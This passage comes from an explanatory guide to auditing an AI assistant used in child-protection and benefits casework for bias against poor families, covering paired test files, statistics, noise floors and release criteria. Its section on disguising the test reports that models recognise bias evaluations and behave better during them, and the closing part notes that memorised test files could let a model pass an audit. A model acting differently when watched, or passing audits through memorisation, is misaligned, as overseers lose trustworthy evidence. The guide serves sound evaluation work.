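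*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method. The researchers asked ten models how urgently sick children needed care, then added one phrase to each case, such as a note about unstable housing or a lack of insurance. They told the models in the prompt to ignore such details, but the small model Qwen2.5-7B still changed 16.0% of its ratings. A version the researchers had trained on triage cases changed 5.3%.

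The list of things to ignore also included concerns about safety at home. Ignoring such concerns may be defensible when a nurse is deciding how urgent a fever is, but it would be absurd in child protection. The auditor and experienced caseworkers need to agree on which facts should matter before anyone writes a pair of test cases.

### Scoring actions and tone

A single score for harshness would mix things that hardship should change with things it should not. The auditor should score each answer three times:

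| Score | What counts | What hardship should change |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive action | Suggesting an investigation, a benefit stop or a removal | Seldom anything |
| Supportive action | Offering money, food, housing aid, transport or childcare | The kind and amount of help |
| Tone | Blaming or excusing the parent, or claiming more than the file shows | Nothing |

"Seldom" allows for cases where help makes coercion unnecessary, such as when paid childcare means a child is no longer left alone. The auditor should list these cases before the test and analyse them separately. Otherwise, the auditor could dismiss any awkward result as an exception.

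The cause of the hardship may influence how much help a model offers. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people who asked for help with rent, medical bills or education. People whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received on average $469 more than people who had brought it on themselves, for instance by quitting a job in the hope of a better one. This matches how people tend to judge who deserves help, but a child's needs are the same however the parent lost the job. Some pairs of test cases should therefore differ only in the reason the family has no money.

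Two people should score each answer without knowing which version it came from. A mention of rent arrears would reveal the version, so someone else should black out the money details before the scorers rate intrusive action and tone.

### The main test

Suppose the auditor runs 500 pairs in which nothing suggests that the child is in danger, with these invented results:

| | Other version: investigate | Other version: don't investigate | Total |
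|---|---|---|---|
| Poor version: investigate | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Poor version: don't investigate | 25 | 275 | 300 |
| Total | 165 | 335 | 500 |

The assistant suggests an investigation in 40% of the poor versions and 33% of the others, a gap of 7 points. In 415 pairs it gives the same advice both times. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 85 pairs in which the advice differs. If hardship had no effect, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and the split would be close to 42 and 43. Here it is 60 and 25:

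> McNemar statistic = (60 − 25)² ÷ (60 + 25) = 35² ÷ 85 = 14.4

The top of the fraction measures how lopsided the split is. The bottom is the value that the top would have on average if only chance were at work, so a fair assistant would score about 1. Chance pushes the statistic above 3.84 in about 5% of audits, and above 14.4 less than once in 4,000. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 3.4 to 10.6 points. (With fewer than about 25 differing pairs, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.)

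Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the 40% and the 33% came from two separate groups of 500 families, the equivalent statistic would be only 5.3, because one group might already have had worse problems. But the calculation assumes 500 unrelated files. If the auditor makes ten pairs from each of 50 files, pairs from the same file will tend to give similar results, and the evidence will look stronger than it is.

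A gap of seven percentage points would matter in practice, because for every 10,000 reports about poor families with no sign of danger, this assistant would suggest 700 more investigations than for similar families with money. Somebody should read the 60 pairs to find out what triggered the suggestions. The auditor can run the same test on supportive action, which the agency wants the assistant to suggest more often for poor families. The assistant fails that test if it offers help with the rent no more often to families in arrears than to similar families who are not.

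### Testing for missed danger

An assistant could pass the main test by never suggesting an investigation. The auditor therefore needs a second group of files that describe a clear danger, such as a toddler alone at night or a baby with an unexplained bruise, each written once with hardship and once without. The auditor counts the danger as caught only if the assistant's answer names it and puts the urgent step first.

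Suppose that in 200 such cases the assistant catches 190 dangers when the file doesn't mention hardship and 176 when it does. The number of children it misses rises from 10 to 24, although the detection rate falls only from 95% to 88%. For McNemar's test, the auditor also needs to know how many dangers the assistant caught in only one version of the file. If it caught 18 only in the version without hardship and 4 only in the version with it, the statistic is 14² ÷ 22, or 8.9. The smallest possible statistic is 5.8, and a difference that large would still be unlikely to arise by chance. It comes from a split of 24 to 10, because the assistant missed only 10 dangers without hardship and so can't have caught more than 10 solely in the version with it.

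This assistant mistakes hardship for danger in safe homes and excuses danger in unsafe ones. An auditor who pooled all 700 pairs, counting each caught danger as a call for action, would find 376 calls for the poor versions and 355 for the others. The gap would be only 3 percentage points, hiding most of the problem, because the two errors partly cancel out in the total.

High overall accuracy can also hide missed children. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a Latin American country's child-welfare model, which scored 3.9 million children. The model ranked children whom the authorities later separated from their families above other children 94% of the time, but at the cut-off the auditors examined, it missed about one in four of the separated children. The 94% was high mostly because the model easily recognised the great majority of children, who were never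 at risk.

### Measuring the noise floor

A language model can give different answers to the same file, and the noise floor is the rate at which it does so. Some of the 85 pairs might therefore have differed without any change in the family's money. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise floor by running six models on 16 invented medical cases, most of them ten times. The paper's main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, made a different decision in 8.7% of comparisons between repeated runs of the same case. Across the six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

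The floor also depended on the decision. Haiku changed its answer in only 2.2% of comparisons when asked about intensive care, but in 17.9% when asked whether to be cautious with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for when to be cautious. An auditor who finds a high floor should first check whether the question is too vague. "Is this family a concern?" will probably get less stable answers than "Does the file show who is with the children tonight?"

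It is tempting to compare the share of differing pairs with the floor and declare the assistant fair if they match. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is a mistake:

> expected share of differing pairs = average floor of the two versions + (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the assistant suggests an investigation for each version, and the floor for a version is 2p(1 − p). If p₁ is 40% for the poor family and p₂ is 30% for the other, the floors are 48% and 42%, which average 45%. The expected share of differing pairs is 46%, so a serious ten-point bias raises it only one point above the average floor.

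McNemar's test avoids this problem because noise alone splits the differing pairs evenly, however many there are. In the invented audit, 17% of the pairs differ, and they split 60 to 25. A noise floor of 17% could explain how many pairs differ, but not why the split is so uneven.

In an early pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues changed the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and 6 of 24 decisions changed. This is weak evidence of bias, because 5 of 24 also changed when they repeated the test with the original patient. They had also accidentally reworded one prompt, which may have affected both counts.

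Developers can make a model's answers less random by lowering a setting called temperature, but even setting it to zero doesn't always remove the randomness. At zero, three of four models on the researchers' own computer gave the same answers when rerun, while a model on an outside company's servers still gave different answers in 22 of 960 comparisons. The auditor should use the same temperature and servers that the caseworkers will use. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, estimated the floor by running 500 cases twice through Gemini 3 Flash, but it used a different hosting service from its main test, which makes the estimate less useful.

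Repeating a file word for word also isn't a complete baseline, because a model may react to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they only reworded a sentence. When they reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method still clearly detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

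A casework audit can add a third version of each file with a harmless edit of the same length as the one about rent arrears, such as "The family repainted the kitchen two months ago." The audit should count a change in the assistant's output after the arrears edit as bias only if it is larger, or more consistently in one direction, than the change after the kitchen edit.

### How the test can distort the result

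An audit's result can also depend on whether the model rates requests one at a time or side by side. Lukk found that models that saw one request at a time rated Black people's requests for aid 0.09 points higher than white people's on a five-point scale. When the same models ranked requests side by side, they put Asian applicants slightly lower. An auditor who used only one format could have reported bias in either direction, depending on which format they chose.

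Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with applications that differed only in names suggesting race and gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. That difference could be due to chance, so list order mattered about as much as applicants' apparent race or gender, but not reliably more.

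The study also planted false disparities of known size in its results to check what its test could detect. The test measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. A casework auditor can run a similar check by making some answers harsher on poor families without telling the scorers. If the scorers don't notice, a finding of "no bias" is weak evidence that the assistant treats poor families fairly.

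One of their own checks wrongly suggested that rewording the instructions lowered ratings for Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to white ones. This happened because the names suggesting Black applicants had ended up on weaker applications in that part of the test. On the same applications, the effect of the rewording was 0.01 points. The same error can easily occur in casework if the auditor discards unreadable answers and loses more from one version than the other. When either answer in a pair is unreadable, the auditor should therefore discard both.

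Order matters even more if the assistant picks from a menu such as "investigate", "offer help" or "close". *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested 12 models that choose from fixed options. Swapping two of the options changed between 0% and 73% of the choices, depending on the model. The auditor should run every case in both orders. One commercial model declined to choose in 99.5% of ambiguous questions, although its underlying probabilities still leaned towards stereotypes. The auditor should therefore count "not enough information" answers separately rather than as fair.

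### Differences in writing style

Poverty can also affect a file through the way people write. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite 1,000 real complaints to American financial companies in 36 styles that imitated people of different ages, places, education and social status. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but on these complaints the share who got money never differed between groups by more than half a percentage point.

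Wording affected individual decisions more than it affected the average gaps between groups. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. The average gaps stayed small because many of these changes cancelled out, but a person could still lose a refund because of how their complaint was worded. An audit should therefore report the gap between groups and the instability of individual decisions separately.

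Priest also confirmed that the systems responded to the facts in the complaints. Changing material facts, such as adding a documented bank error, moved the outcomes 49 to 387 times as much as the largest style effect. However, the rewrites did not reliably preserve the facts. One AI checker flagged a material change of fact in 3.3% of them and another in 11.7%, and the two barely agreed on which ones (kappa 0.16). Decisions still varied among the rewrites that neither checker flagged. A casework auditor can use a model to write or check pairs, but people should verify them, particularly the line about who is with the children.

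One remedy is to rewrite everyone's words in the same plain style before the assistant reads them. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%, but it reversed two of another system's gaps and didn't make individual decisions noticeably more stable. It also made the complaints less emotional. In casework, rewriting a mother's frightened message about her partner could remove what made it alarming. An agency that rewrites statements for the assistant should audit the rewriting too and show caseworkers the original.

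### Disguising the test

Models often recognise a bias test and may behave better during one. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), measured bias fell sharply when the prompt included a sentence saying it was part of an evaluation. Lukk found a similar pattern when models divided money among applicants. When requests differed only in the applicants' names, most models gave everybody equal shares, and the average gap by race was $36. The gap rose to $121 when the requests also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious.

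A tie is a sensible response to nearly identical text, so equal shares needn't mean that the models were hiding a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Whatever the reason for the ties, an auditor who shows the assistant both versions of an application together will learn very little about how it treats families when it assesses them one at a time.

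Auditors should therefore submit each version in a separate session, in the format caseworkers use, mixed with ordinary work such as correcting a letter. The file should be as long and untidy as a real one, and the request should sound like a caseworker's, such as "Summarise this for the morning meeting" rather than "Rate the risk from 1 to 5".

To check whether the disguise works, the auditor can show the model a request in a new session and ask what it was for. The question should be open, because listed answers can give misleading results. When "fairness test" was a listed answer, Vohra and Ravikiran's models chose it for 70% of the disguised comparisons, but also for 74% of comparisons with no demographic difference. When asked to answer in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias for 2% of the disguised comparisons and none of the single applications. A model's answer doesn't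 prove what it recognised when it handled the original request, but a disguise that fails this check needs more work.

### Auditing use in the field

Test results may not hold in practice. Amsterdam's fraud model seemed to treat groups evenly when tested on old data, but showed a different bias in its live pilot.

The agency should log what was in the file, what the assistant suggested, what the caseworker changed and what the agency then did. It needs all four to tell where a bias comes from. Suppose the assistant suggests investigating 30 of every 100 poor families and 30 of every 100 other families, and caseworkers accept 24 of the suggestions about poor families and 15 of those about the others. Poor families then face more investigations even though the assistant suggested them at the same rate for both groups, so retraining the model wouldn't help. The logs contain sensitive information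 about families and staff, so the agency should limit who can read them.

To measure the assistant's effect, the agency needs a comparison. Grimon and Mills randomly assigned families, which worked because they were testing a score that a screen could show or hide. A caseworker may carry a phrase or habit from the assistant over to the next family, so it is safer to randomly assign whole teams or offices. If ten offices start in random order, one a month, the agency can compare those with the assistant to those still waiting. A simple before-and-after comparison could mistake the effect of a new neglect law or a cold winter for an effect of the assistant. Logging should begin before the first office starts, because patchy records can ruin the comparison, as they did for the county with morning and afternoon meetings.

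Investigations and removals are the easiest outcomes to count, but hospital records depend much less on the agency's own suspicions. The Colorado trial's plan in the AEA RCT Registry lists emergency visits, urgent admissions and injuries, as well as check-ups and vaccinations if there were enough records. Counting the two groups separately makes sense because a good assistant might lead to fewer injuries and more check-ups.

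Serious injuries are rare, however. If 2% of children in an agency's cases go to hospital with an injury each year, an audit would need about 11,000 children whose cases were handled with the assistant, and as many whose cases were handled without it, to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%. Most agencies would have to pool their data. They can learn sooner from outcomes such as how many days a family went without electricity, or how many benefit stops the office later reversed. Counts of reversals could miss wrongful stops among the poorest claimants, who may be the least likely to appeal.

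A danger that both the assistant and the caseworker overlooked won't appear in any log, so the auditor should have experienced caseworkers read a random sample of the files in which the assistant reported nothing urgent. If they read 200 of 2,000 such files and find two missed dangers, the best estimate is 20 in all, though the true number could be anywhere from about 2 to 70. Any family they find to be in danger needs help that day.

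Families can find mistakes that no reader of the file would notice, such as whether the food parcel ever arrived. Where it is safe and lawful, the agency should show parents the factual part of the summary and let them correct it. The auditor can then compare how often poor and better-off parents make corrections, and what kinds they make. Interviews with families should be voluntary and paid, and someone outside the agency should conduct them.

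### When to release and when to stop

The agency should set its limits before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose limits that the assistant happens to meet. These are invented examples:

| Measure | Release only if | Pause if |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in suggested investigations when the file shows no danger | The 95% interval lies within 3 points either way | A later test finds a gap clearly above 3 points |
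| Clear danger | No misses in 300 files with hardship and 300 without | An assistant's answer leaves out an immediate danger in a real case |
| Help that fits the hardship | Suitable help in at least 90% of files | The share falls below 80% in a monthly sample |

Showing that the gap is within the limit takes more than 500 pairs. If 17% of pairs differ, 500 pairs give an interval of about 3.6 points either side of the result, which is too wide even if the differing pairs split evenly. About 725 pairs would be just enough with an exactly even split, and a real audit should have well over 1,000. Averaging several runs of each version would reduce the noise and the number of files needed.

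If the assistant misses none of n test cases that involve danger, its true miss rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, which is 1% for 300 cases. This applies only to dangers like those in the test, so a perfect score on cases of children who are alone at night is no evidence that the assistant will flag bruises.

The assistant in the invented audit fails on both the gap and the missed dangers, so the agency shouldn't release it. The auditor needs new files to test the retrained assistant, because the developers will have seen what went wrong with the old ones. Pausing after a single missed danger is a strict rule, but the pause can be narrow. For example, the agency might stop using the assistant to summarize child-protection files but keep using it to translate letters. One named person should have the power to order a pause the same day, and staff should still know how to work without the tool.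 The agency then has to check recent files for other families who may have been affected.

The auditor should run a new audit whenever the model, the prompt or the specification changes. Companies sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, so the auditor should also rerun some of the danger cases every month. Fifty cases would be enough to reveal a sudden collapse but not a slight decline.

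### Who should run the audit

The supplier and the team that trained the assistant should give the auditor access and answer questions, but they should not choose the cases or score the answers. Much of the research on child-protection scores comes from people with ties to the tools, and an agency can avoid this by hiring outsiders from the start. The audit team needs a statistician, caseworkers from another agency and, for benefits, someone who knows the entitlement rules. It should also include parents and people who were in care as children, and they should help decide both the limits and the scoring. Small agencies could share a team through a regulator or a university.

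The contract should let the auditor publish the results whatever they are. Allegheny County set a helpful precedent with *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of eight documents on its screening tool, published after both a process evaluation and an impact evaluation. The test files should stay private because they come from real families' records, and because a model that had seen them in training could pass the next audit through memorization.
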